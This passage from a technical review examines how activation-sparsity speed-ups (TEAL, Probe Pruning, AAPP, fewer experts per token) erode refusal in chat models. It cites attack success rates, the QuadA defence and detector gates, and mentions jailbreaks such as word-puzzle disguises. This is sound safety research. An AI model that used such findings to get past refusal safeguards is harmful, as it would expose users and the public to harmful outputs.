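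The activations inside the feed-forward block are more concentrated around zero than a normal distribution, so the error is smaller. A Laplace distribution fits them better, and the same calculation with it gives an error of about 18% at 50% sparsity. These errors are for a single matrix, and a 32-layer model has 224 such matrices.

Skipping neurons by threshold preserves most abilities fairly well at moderate sparsity. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, with speeds measured on an A6000 graphics card.

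| Sparsity | Average of six tests | PIQA (everyday physics) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | Perplexity | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 80.8% | 49.8% | 5.87 | 1.00× |
| 25% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 48.9% | 5.94 | 1.22× |
| 40% | 66.2% | 80.5% | 43.8% | 6.21 | 1.42× |
| 50% | 63.4% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 6.67 | 1.63× |
| 65% | 53.0% | 77.2% | 17.5% | 9.06 | – |

At 50% sparsity, the model lost nearly a quarter of its arithmetic score while perplexity rose by 14%. Larger models lost less, with Llama-3-70B falling from 81.1% to 78.2% on GSM8K.

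### Harmful requests under TEAL

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (USENIX Security conference, 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how TEAL affects refusal. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, without an added attack, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a classifier to count harmful replies. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. In the table, the errors are calculated with Liu and colleagues' formula, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

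| Sparsity | Expected error per matrix | Perplexity | Harmful replies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8.05 | 1 | 0.19% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.05 | 26 | 5.00% |
| 25% | 9% | 8.09 | 150 | 28.85% |
| 50% | 27% | 8.57 | 297 | 57.12% |
| 90% | 75% | 206.47 | – | 0.02% |

With a quarter of the activations removed, the model gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests, and perplexity rose by half a per cent. Random variation can't explain the rise from 1 harmful reply to 150, and even the rise to 26 is far larger than it would produce.

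This result fits the pattern that the first section gave as the sign of refusal failing first, with many more harmful answers at a sparsity level where accuracy is still within 1% of the dense model's. Perplexity alone can't show that accuracy held up, because it barely changed in Liu and colleagues' tests when the model got worse at arithmetic. But at 25% sparsity, average accuracy in those tests was also within 1% of the dense model's, and the GSM8K score had fallen by less than a point. Those figures come from Llama-3-8B without chat training, so accuracy and harmful answers were measured in separate studies, on two related models. Nobody has published accuracy and refusal for the same model under TEAL.

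The 25% row is better evidence than the 50% row, despite its lower attack success rate, because at 50% other abilities are failing too. An operator would have little reason to accept the loss of refusal at 25%, where generation is only 1.22 times as fast on an A6000 and 1.11 times as fast on an A100.

The 0.02% figure for 90% sparsity is not reliable evidence about refusal. One harmful reply out of 520 is 0.19%, so 0.02% is about a tenth of a reply. It could be an average over ten runs, but Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and all the other TEAL figures correspond to whole numbers of replies. It may be a misprint. Even if it is correct, a model with a perplexity of 206 produces unusable text, so the absence of harmful answers does not mean that refusal has recovered.

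### Reasons for caution

Zhang and colleagues trained the standard HarmBench classifier further before using it to judge replies, because it had marked some harmless replies as harmful. In one of these, the model solved a word puzzle that spelled out a question about money laundering, then explained that laundering is illegal. For the extra training, they labelled 120 replies to prompts of this kind by hand. They give no figures for how well the retrained classifier agrees with people.

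Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the same judge found only one harmful reply from the dense model. The judge would have to make many more mistakes on the sparse model's replies, for instance because they were garbled. Perplexity on Wikipedia text does not rule this out, since it measures how well the model predicts an article, not whether its replies make sense. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) checks this more directly by computing each reply's perplexity under the original model.

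That study also shows that an attack success rate can miss lost refusals. On harmful prompts, a refusal classifier and a safety judge disagreed about roughly one reply in ten. In 92% of those cases, the reply contained no explicit refusal but the judge rated it safe. Zhang and colleagues count only harmful replies, so their figures may understate how many explicit refusals TEAL removed.

The prompt format is a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues used the same template, "Below is an instruction that describes a task", for every request to every model. Developers train each chat model with its own markers for the user's turn and the reply, and refusal may be less reliable without them. The dense Llama model refused almost everything in this format too, so the template alone did not break refusal. But it may have weakened refusal enough for a small error to make the model answer. Repeating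 the test with Llama's own format would show how much of the effect remains.

Zhang and colleagues may also have applied only part of TEAL. They describe errors at only two points in the feed-forward block and do not say whether they sparsified the attention part. At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose by 6% in their test and by 14% in Liu and colleagues' test. At 90%, it was 206 in the first and 414,100 in the second. The models and test settings differ, but a gap this wide suggests that Zhang and colleagues used a milder version of the method. If so, full TEAL at the same sparsity level could damage refusal more.

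Zhang and colleagues do not state, however, whether they sparsified the prompt. TEAL normally leaves it dense and drops activations only during generation. Liu and colleagues found that sparsifying a prompt's opening tokens did much more damage than sparsifying the rest. Since refusal builds up while the model reads, sparsifying the prompt as well could weaken refusal more than normal use would.

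No independent group appears to have repeated the TEAL test, so the central result still rests on one model, one prompt format and one judge. Repeating the test would be easy, because Zhang and colleagues released their code as *Artifact* (2025), with a script for the safety assessment.

The TEAL result also does not carry over directly to learned predictors such as Deja Vu's. A predictor can miss a strong activation, which TEAL cannot, but in a ReLU model with good predictions, it may cause less error overall than TEAL. TEAL weakened refusal even though it kept the largest activations, so a rule that keeps them may still fail to preserve refusal. Either refusal depends partly on many small activations, or the errors from dropping small activations throughout the model add up until the neurons behind refusal receive the wrong input.

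### What zero harmful replies would establish

Some tests of sparse models will find no harmful replies at all. How reassuring that is depends on the number of requests. If the true rate of harmful replies is $q$ and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ requests is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

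Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 requests, it gives an upper limit of 0.58%, or about one harmful reply in 173 requests. A model that passed the test without a failure could therefore still give 5,800 harmful replies to a million such requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 test requests, and lowering it to 0.01% requires 30,000.

The limit is higher if the judge misses harmful replies. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier detected only 56% of the successful attacks. At that detection rate, finding no harmful replies to 520 requests would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

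The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test. AdvBench consists of plain requests, so a perfect score on it would not show how a model responds to disguised ones.

### Random noise in ten models

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with simulated errors instead of TEAL. They first recorded the errors that several speed-up methods caused in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Errors at the block's input roughly followed a normal distribution, and errors in the neurons' activations roughly followed a Laplace distribution. The researchers then added random noise of each kind to ten chat models and increased the noise until the attack success rate peaked.

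| Model | No noise | Noise at the block's input | Noise in activations | Perplexity (none / input / activations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 56.7% | 49.8% | 7.84 / 7.91 / 10.96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 7.07 / 8.05 / 18.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 69.2% | 67.5% | 8.05 / 14.79 / 11.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.0% | 82.6% | 32.4% | 6.71 / 24.79 / 9.46 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.8% | 79.5% | 44.7% | 6.86 / 21.43 / 7.45 |
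| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 6.13 / 6.40 / 6.24 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.2% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 4.61 / 12.09 / 19.31 |
| Zephyr-7B | 22.3% | 88.3% | 82.4% | 7.01 / 7.76 / 9.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.4% | 52.2% | 73.8% | 8.46 / 14.01 / 23.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 5.74 / 5.81 / 21.54 |

The paper's main example is Llama-3.1-8B, in which the attack success rate rose from 0.19% to 69.23%. Zhang and colleagues say this had almost no effect on the model's usefulness, which is hard to accept because perplexity nearly doubled, from 8.05 to 14.79. The TEAL rows are better evidence that refusal fails before usefulness in this model. Among the noise tests, the clearest cases are Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, in which the attack success rate rose by 55 and 37 points while perplexity rose by about 1%.

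For the other models, the noise level that does the most harm to safety has often degraded ordinary text too, so this peak is not the most informative point. Zhang and colleagues report that, as noise increased, the attack success rate generally rose for a while before perplexity changed much, then fell as the models began to produce strings such as "I'm I'm I'm". Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B answered many harmful requests even without noise, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

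Random noise is a rough version of the control suggested in the first section, because it disturbs the model without selecting neurons. It weakened refusal in all ten models. Refusal therefore seems fragile under many kinds of disturbance, and a better rule for choosing neurons may not be enough to preserve it. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), random changes to one layer's activations also made several aligned models answer many requests they had refused.

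Thresholding may still be worse for refusal than other changes to activations. Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that round activations to fewer bits, and methods that replace the activation function with polynomials so that a model can run on encrypted data.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TEAL, 25% sparsity | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| TEAL, 50% sparsity | 8.57 | 57.1% |
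| SmoothQuant, 8-bit activations | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit activations | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| NEXUS, polynomials | 12.93 | 21.2% |
| Iron, polynomials | 43.74 | 58.1% |

TEAL at 25% sparsity produced more harmful replies than NEXUS did, although NEXUS raised perplexity far more. Small activations may matter more for refusal than for predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity may also be insensitive to this kind of error. A comparison that matched the methods on several abilities, not only perplexity, could separate these explanations.

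### Why the early layers matter most

Zhang and colleagues varied which layers received noise to find out where it does the most damage. Nearly all the loss of refusal came from noise in the first few layers (0–3 in the Llama and Phi models, 0–4 in Mixtral, Zephyr and the Qwen models, and 0–6 in Mistral-7B). Noise in later layers alone had almost no effect.

An error in an early layer passes through every layer after it, so it can disrupt more of the computation than an error near the end. The result therefore does not show that the early layers determine whether the model refuses. It is compatible with the evidence that safety neurons are concentrated in the middle layers of some models, because those neurons can only detect a harmful request if the earlier layers pass on a usable representation of it.

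It does suggest leaving the first few layers dense as a precaution. In a 32-layer model, exempting four layers would give up only about an eighth of the saving. TEAL gives every layer the same overall sparsity level. NeuroPrefetcher already runs at least the first 14 layers densely, though it does so to preserve accuracy. Some pruning methods also exempt layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether TEAL with dense early layers would keep refusing.

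Zhang and colleagues compared first-layer internal states in Llama-2-7B and Phi-3-Mini at the last token of harmful requests from AdvBench and of harmless instructions. In a two-dimensional plot for Llama-2-7B, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups in the dense model. With errors added, the harmful prompts spread out and overlapped with the harmless ones. The average cosine similarity among harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the errors move harmful requests into the region of harmless ones, so the model no longer recognises them as harmful.

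The plot gives some support to this explanation, but the similarity figures give less. They measure how alike the harmful prompts are, not how close they are to harmless ones, and any random noise would make them less alike. If independent noise adds a fraction $r$ to the squared length of each state, the similarity between two states falls from $c$ to about

$$\frac{c}{1+r}.$$

With $r=0.3$, a similarity of 0.52 falls to 0.40 without any movement towards harmless prompts. Harmless prompts would scatter in the same way. A stronger test would measure each prompt's position along the refusal direction before and after skipping, and check whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones the model then answered.

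### QuadA: training the model to refuse despite errors

An operator who adds skipping to an open model often has neither the data nor the computing power to repair its refusal behaviour afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that developers train models before release to withstand errors like those skipping introduces. Their method, QuadA, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one.

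QuadA has three additions:

1. It adds noise to the model's activations during training, at the strength that had caused the most harmful replies.
2. It adds this noise only in the sensitive early layers.
3. It rewards the model for giving different prompts similar internal states in the first layer, to counteract the scattering seen in the plot.

The loss that training minimises is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\varepsilon}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\varepsilon}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_i),f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_j)\big)\big].$$

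Here $\pi^{\varepsilon}(y|x)$ is the probability that the model, with noise $\varepsilon$, gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The preferred (safe) reply is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. The first part of the loss falls as the noisy model favours the safe reply more strongly than the reference does. The second part falls as the first-layer states $f_1^{\varepsilon}$ of two prompts become more similar. The constant $\beta=0.1$ controls how far the model may move from the reference, and $\lambda=0.5$ controls how much the similarity counts.

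The formula in the paper adds noise to the reference model too, but the version on Zhang and colleagues' project page does not. The project page's version fits the stated aim better because training then compares the disturbed model with the original safe one.

Zhang and colleagues trained all ten models on 73,900 preference examples and tested them again under the noise that had been most harmful. The highest attack success rate was 1.05%, for Mixtral. Six of the ten models gave no harmful replies, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.58%.

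After the same training without noise, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful replies to 61.8% of requests under noise, compared with 69.2% before training and 0.2% after QuadA. Ordinary safety training therefore does little to make refusal resistant to internal errors. Adding noise to every layer did not improve safety further and raised perplexity substantially.

One result casts some doubt on how well the repair would work in practice. When Zhang and colleagues made the training noise 10% stronger than the most harmful level, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 45.8% instead of 0.2%, although such a small mismatch would normally be expected to weaken protection only slightly. If the method works only with such a precise match, it may not protect against real skipping, whose errors depend on the prompt and vary with the rule and the sparsity level. However, models trained at the right strength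 stayed safe over a wide range of test noise.

QuadA also helped against prompts designed to defeat refusal. The DRA attack, which hides a request in a word puzzle, succeeded 75.3% of the time against the original Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% after ordinary preference training and 0.2% after QuadA. The highest success rate for any attack on a QuadA-trained model was 10.4%, for DRA on Phi-3.5-Mini. Zhang and colleagues trained their judge to be more lenient on replies to DRA, so these figures should be checked with another judge.

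Zhang and colleagues did not run the retrained models with TEAL, so nobody has shown that QuadA restores refusal when a model skips real activations. They also did not measure over-refusal. A model that refused every request would score 0% on all their safety tests, and perplexity on Wikipedia text would not reveal this. Over-refusal is a real possibility because the similarity term pulls all pairs of training prompts together, not just harmful ones, which could make it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training that spreads refusal over more neurons, described in the previous section, passed a test of over-refusal, but it has not been tested with skipping either.

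### Reducing the error instead

Another approach is to make thresholding less damaging in the first place. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, a paper at the ICML conference, add a constant correction to each layer. Their method, SPON, replaces a matrix's sparse output $W s(x)$ with

$$W s(x)+W\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts only $\alpha$, so that the sparse model's predictions match the dense model's on Wikipedia text. Because $W\alpha$ never changes, the software can compute it once and add it at almost no cost.

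SPON helps most at high sparsity. For Llama3-8B at 60% sparsity, perplexity was 11.62 with TEAL alone and 9.63 with SPON, compared with 6.75 for the dense model. At 50%, SPON lowered it from 8.34 to 7.83. At 25%, where Zhang and colleagues found a large loss of refusal, SPON made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 6.88 to 6.92.

A constant can correct only the part of the error that is common to many inputs. In the simplest case, the best correction equals the average error on the calibration text. Suppose thresholding lowers the refusal signal by 1 on harmful requests and by 0 on other text, and one in a thousand calibration tokens comes from a harmful request. The average error is then 0.001, so the correction restores only a thousandth of the signal lost on a harmful request. SPON could do more if thresholding weakens refusal by shifting the internal state in a similar way on many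 inputs. But in Llama3-8B, the correction reduced the average distance between the sparse and dense models' internal states only from 8.69 to 8.21, so most of the difference remained.

Xu and colleagues evaluated SPON on perplexity and on benchmarks of common sense, mathematics, medical knowledge and truthfulness, none of which measures refusal. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text would be simple, because SPON is already trained to match the dense model's output.

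SATS keeps CATS's rule for skipping neurons but changes how it sets the cut-offs. Paul, Yi and Yang (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models*, observed that the same sparsity level can distort one layer's output much more than another's. For each layer, they therefore measure the average relative error that a cut-off $t$ causes on calibration text,

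$$\text{Err}(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert y-\tilde y_t\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert+\epsilon}\right],$$

where $y$ is the block's dense output, $\tilde y_t$ its output with the threshold, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. They choose the largest cut-off that keeps this error within a set budget, and adjust the budget until the whole model reaches the desired sparsity. Layers that tolerate skipping well then lose more neurons than sensitive ones.

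SATS's gains over CATS are modest. With 44% of neurons skipped, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.2% over seven benchmarks with SATS and 75.4% with CATS, compared with 77.1% for the dense model. With about 45% skipped, Qwen 3 8B averaged 74.3% with SATS and 74.0% with CATS, compared with 75.7% for the dense model. Paul and colleagues measured quality only with perplexity and these benchmarks, which test common sense, science and reading, so their results do not show whether SATS preserves refusal better than CATS. The error budget is an average over calibration text, so large errors on rare harmful requests would barely affect it.

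Paul and colleagues also let the model switch between dense and sparse computation for each token. For each token in the vocabulary, they measure how much worse the sparse model predicts the next word, store the average as a score in a table, and run the dense block for the tokens with the highest scores. The scores ignore context, so "kill" gets the same score in a question about a computer process as in a question about a person. The table could still help at the start of a reply, where a few tokens often determine whether the model refuses. If the calibration text included refusals, their opening words might score high enough for the model to run them densely.

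## Choosing what to skip from a probe of the prompt

Some methods use a learned predictor to estimate which neurons will be active, and others apply a threshold after the model has computed the activations. Another approach runs a small sample of the input through part of the model and uses the resulting activations to decide what to skip for the whole input. Because these activations come from the current input, the method could in principle detect neurons that respond to a harmful request.

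### How Probe Pruning works

Le, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Pruning*, a paper at the ICLR conference, introduced this approach. Their software leaves out channels, which here means feed-forward neurons and whole attention heads. Despite its name, the method is a form of dynamic sparsity, because the software chooses again for each batch of prompts. It repeats these steps at each attention part and each feed-forward block:

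1. Rank the tokens by the length of their internal state and keep the top half. Rank the prompts in the same way and keep the top 5%, which is one prompt in a batch of 20. The selected tokens form the probe.
2. Run the probe through the block as far as its last matrix and record each channel's activations.
3. Blend these with stored statistics from calibration data.
4. Score every channel, drop those with the lowest scores, and run the whole batch through the rest.

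The probe takes about 1.5% of the computation of the dense model. Before blending, the score of neuron $k$ is

$$I_k=\Big(\sum_{t} a_k(t)^2\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i w_{ik}^4},$$

where $a_k(t)$ is its activation on probe token $t$ and $w_{ik}$ is the $i$-th number in its column of outgoing weights. A neuron therefore scores highly if it responds strongly to the probe and has large outgoing weights. In the four-neuron example from the first section, the scores are 4, 0, 0.16 and 2.25, so at 50% sparsity the method would drop neurons 2 and 3.

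Squaring the activations gives more weight to neurons that respond strongly to a few tokens. CoreInfer's count ranks a neuron that responds only to a 10-token harmful request below one that responds to 97 tokens of the surrounding story. If the first neuron's activation is 4 on each of its tokens and the second's is 1, their sums of squares are 160 and 97. Probe Pruning would therefore rank the first neuron higher if the two had equal outgoing weights and the probe included the request.

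The blending rule also favours strong responses. If $p$ is a channel's squared activation in the probe and $v$ is the stored value, the blended value is

$$\frac{p^2+v^2}{p+v}.$$

For $p=9$ and $v=1$ this gives 8.2, while a plain average would give 5. A channel that was weakly active on the calibration text can therefore still be kept if the current prompt activates it strongly. But the rule is symmetrical, so a channel that was strongly active on the calibration text and is weakly active now also gets 8.2 and ranks equally when the method chooses which channels to keep.

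Le and colleagues computed their stored statistics from 2,000 calibration samples of C4 web text. After each batch, the software updates the statistics of the channels it kept, weighting the old value at 99% and the new one at 1%. If a channel is kept in every batch, the calibration data's share of its statistics falls to $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, after 100 batches. Adding harmful requests to the calibration data might therefore help only for a while on a server that receives mostly harmless prompts.

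The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B with 40% of its channels removed. FLAP is a static method that chooses channels once, from calibration data.

| Method | Perplexity | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 6.0 | 64.0% |
| FLAP | 38.9 | 54.9% |
| Probe Pruning | 16.8 | 56.6% |
| Probe Pruning with the whole batch as the probe | 13.6 | 58.7% |

Using the whole batch as the probe takes more computation than running the dense model, so it is useful only for showing how well a perfect probe would do. At 20% pruning, ordinary Probe Pruning had a perplexity of 8.1 and averaged 62.8% on seven tests of common sense, reading and science. Le and colleagues tested four base models without chat training and left adversarial prompts to future work.

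### What the probe can miss

Probe Pruning, unlike TEAL and CoreInfer, skips channels while the model is processing the prompt, so its errors could weaken refusal before the reply begins.

On a busy server, the probe may also contain none of the harmful request. With the default settings, one prompt in 20 determines the channels for the whole batch at each block. If a harmful request is not selected, the model processes it with channels chosen for other users' prompts. A person running the model on one prompt at a time would not have this problem.

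The way the method picks tokens is another weakness. *OCP* (Ji and Sun, 2026) found almost no correlation between the length of a token's internal state and the size of the activations it causes in the feed-forward block (0.10 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.09 in LLaMA3-8B). The model rescales each state before the block uses it, which removes most of the information in its length. Ji and Sun instead weight each number in the rescaled state by the size of the model weights that multiply it, which raises the correlation to 0.997.

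They also compared the channels each method pruned with those a whole-batch probe would have pruned. In LLaMA-2-7B's feed-forward blocks on Wikipedia text, the average overlap (shared channels divided by all channels on either list) was 0.54 for a static choice, 0.60 for Probe Pruning and 0.68 for OCP. For lists of equal length, that means about 70%, 75% and 81% of the channels were the same. In the attention parts, Probe Pruning was hardly better than the static choice. So although Probe Pruning adapts to the input, many of its choices are the ones that calibration data alone would have produced.

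At 40% pruning, OCP lowered perplexity from 16.8 to 12.5, partly by pruning the middle layers more and the early and late layers less. That could weaken refusal, since by one count Llama-2-7B's safety neurons are concentrated in the middle layers. Ji and Sun tested OCP on perplexity and reasoning but not on refusal.

### Reserving channels for harmful prompts

Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), a variant published in November 2025, also checks whether a prompt looks harmful. It compares the probe with two stored activation profiles, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, AAPP keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts and skips others instead, so the amount of computation stays the same.

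A simple version of such a rule measures cosine similarity and treats the prompt as harmful if

$$\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmful}})>\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $h$ holds the probe's channel activity and the two $\mu$ are the stored profiles. Suppose a block has four channels and can afford to compute two.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Similarity to harmless profile | Similarity to harmful profile |
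|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profile | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Harmful profile | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Disguised harmful request | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Channel 4 responds mainly to harmful prompts. If the scores equal the activity in the table, ordinary Probe Pruning keeps channels 1 and 2 for the plain request and drops channel 4, because its activity, 3, is only the third highest. The gate classifies the plain request as harmful and keeps channels 1 and 4, the two most active in the harmful profile. It misclassifies the disguised request as harmless and drops channel 4.

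### How much refusal the gate recovered

AAPP's developers tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Each disguised harmful prompt combines two to seven tricks that people have used against chatbots, such as inventing a research project that needs a patient's therapy records.

With 30% of its channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time with AAPP, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. AAPP's refusal rate was 1.5 times that of ordinary Probe Pruning, with the same amount of computation. Even a test with 200 prompts per method could reliably distinguish 57% from 38%, but not 38% from 32%.

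The low rate for ordinary Probe Pruning is evidence that choosing channels by input does not by itself protect refusal. The method used real activations from the prompt and still did only slightly better than random selection. Le and colleagues' results sharpen the contrast with general ability. LLaMA-2-7B lost 1.2 points of average accuracy at 20% pruning and 7.4 points at 40%, so the loss at 30% is probably in between. However, those figures come from the base model and a setup that pruned different layers.

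It is harder to say how much pruning reduced refusal in the first place, because the developers gave the unpruned model a perfect score by definition. Unpruned models often answer WildJailbreak's disguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that Tulu2-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of them. If the unpruned Llama-2-7B-chat also answers some of them, part of the gap between 57% and 100% may not be due to pruning. The comparison between AAPP and ordinary Probe Pruning is more reliable because it does not depend on this baseline. Some figures in the AAPP paper's text disagree with its table, so small differences deserve little weight.

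Removing 30% of channels at random can also damage a model badly, so many of the 68% of replies that were not refusals may have been incoherent.

The developers never pruned the first six layers or the last three. In the noise experiments described in the previous section, errors in the first few layers damaged refusal the most. Le and colleagues also did not prune the first three layers, because doing so makes the model worse. But the model still refused rarely under ordinary Probe Pruning, which suggests that keeping the first six layers dense is not enough to preserve refusal. Exempting layers also makes the "30%" figure ambiguous. If it is an average over all 32 layers, as in Le and colleagues' work, the 23 middle layers lost about 42% of their channels. If it applies only to the pruned layers, the whole model lost about 22%.

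The other two models tested were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. All three are mid-sized. Larger models tend to tolerate more sparsity, so they might lose less of their refusal behaviour and benefit less from a gate.

### The gate is a detector

AAPP can fail because the gate misses a harmful prompt or because the reserved channels are not enough to restore refusal. Suppose the gate catches a share $d$ of harmful prompts, the model refuses a share $r$ of those, and it refuses the missed ones at the ordinary rate of 38%. The overall refusal rate is then

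$$d\,r+(1-d)\times 0.38=0.57.$$

If the gate caught every prompt, the reserved channels restored refusal only to 57%, and a better choice of channels would be needed. If the reserved channels restored refusal completely ($r=1$), the gate caught only 31% of the prompts, and a better detector would be needed. A test that forces the gate open for every harmful prompt would show which case is closer to the truth.

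Research on similar detectors suggests that missed prompts could be a large part of the problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states at the end of a prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, the classifiers were over 99% accurate on new examples from the datasets used to train them. But they recognised between 2% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, depending on the training data. Many of these requests were undisguised, so a gate may miss even a direct request if its wording differs from the examples used to build the stored profile.

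Wang and colleagues' classifiers had learned the form of harmful prompts more than the meaning. When they replaced the harmful part of each AdvBench request with something innocent, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb, a Qwen classifier still marked about 74% of the requests as harmful. High accuracy on familiar prompts, such as the 95% that Wei and colleagues got from single attention heads, is therefore weak evidence that a gate will work on unfamiliar ones.

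Detectors trained on more varied data do better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of prompts and tested each detector on a collection left out of its training. They measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On HarmBench, a detector for Llama-3.1-8B scored about 81%, and 91% when they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt. Detectors still do worse on unseen collections than on familiar ones, by 8 to 16 points in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026).

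Part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results comes from the measure used. A detector can rank prompts well and still miss most harmful ones if its cut-off is too high. David and Fomin describe their detector's recall, at a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless prompts, as comparable to the 43% another team reported.

A gate that reserves channels can use a lower cut-off than a filter that blocks prompts, because a false alarm does not directly cause a refusal. However, the reserved channels displace others that a harmless prompt may need, and they could make the model refuse it. The harmless profile should probably include disguised harmless prompts, so that the gate does not treat disguise as a sign of harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* found a similar effect in training: a model trained only on the harmful half of WildJailbreak refused 54.4% of disguised harmless prompts, while one trained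 on all four kinds of prompt refused 1.6%.

### Spending more on suspect prompts

AI companies already use lightweight detectors to decide which prompts get more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), a detector that reads Claude's activations screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines whatever it flags. Anthropic estimated the extra computation at about 1% for one model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combining such a detector with a small classifier protected better than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly pairs a lightweight detector with a language model that needs more computation.

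When one of these screens misses a harmful prompt, the model behind it can still refuse, but a prompt that AAPP's gate misses goes to a model that pruning has already made less likely to refuse. A disguise that gets a prompt past the gate therefore removes the gate's protection for the kind of request that even a dense model may refuse only by a small margin.

A gate could also send suspect prompts to the dense model instead of reserving a few channels for them. If it flagged 10% of prompts, the average saving from 30% pruning would fall only to 27%, and the model would keep its full refusal behaviour on the flagged prompts. A false alarm would slow the response without reducing accuracy, so the operator could set the cut-off low enough to catch more disguised requests. All the weights would have to be available, as Probe Pruning already requires.

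## Using fewer experts per token

The methods described so far add a selection rule to a model that normally computes all its neurons. A mixture-of-experts model has such a rule built in. Each layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small network called the router scores every expert for the current token, and the model runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. It multiplies each one's output by a weight based on its score and adds the results. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. Mixtral, an early example, runs 2 of 8 experts per token, and Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896.

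Developers train the router and experts together, usually with a fixed $k$. The model therefore learns to refuse with most of its experts idle, so the right baseline is the original model at its trained $k$, not one that runs every expert. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports that performance soon drops when $k$ rises above its trained value.

To speed up a trained model, an operator can run fewer experts per token than were used in training. This takes a one-line settings change in llama.cpp and in vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users.

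### What a smaller k removes

Suppose a model has eight experts and was trained with $k = 4$, and the router gives the scores below for one token. Some models use the scores directly as weights. Others renormalise them, dividing each selected score by the sum of the selected scores so that the weights add up to 1.

| Expert | Score | Renormalised weight, $k=4$ | Renormalised weight, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
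| 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.275 | 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.200 | – |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.150 | – |
| 5–8 | 0.20 in total | – | – |

Without renormalisation, cutting $k$ from four to two lowers the total weight from 0.80 to 0.52, so the experts contribute about a third less relative to the rest of the model's internal state. With renormalisation, the total stays at 1, and the weights of experts 1 and 2 each rise by 54%.

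The effect on refusal depends on which experts contribute to it. If only expert 3 pushes the internal state along the refusal direction, its contribution disappears with or without renormalisation. If only expert 1 does, its contribution grows by 54% with renormalisation and stays the same without it. Removing experts can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. An expert with a low score can still have a large output, so the cut can remove a large contribution, much as CATS can drop a strongly active neuron whose gate value is low.

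### Two thirds of the experts are enough for benchmarks

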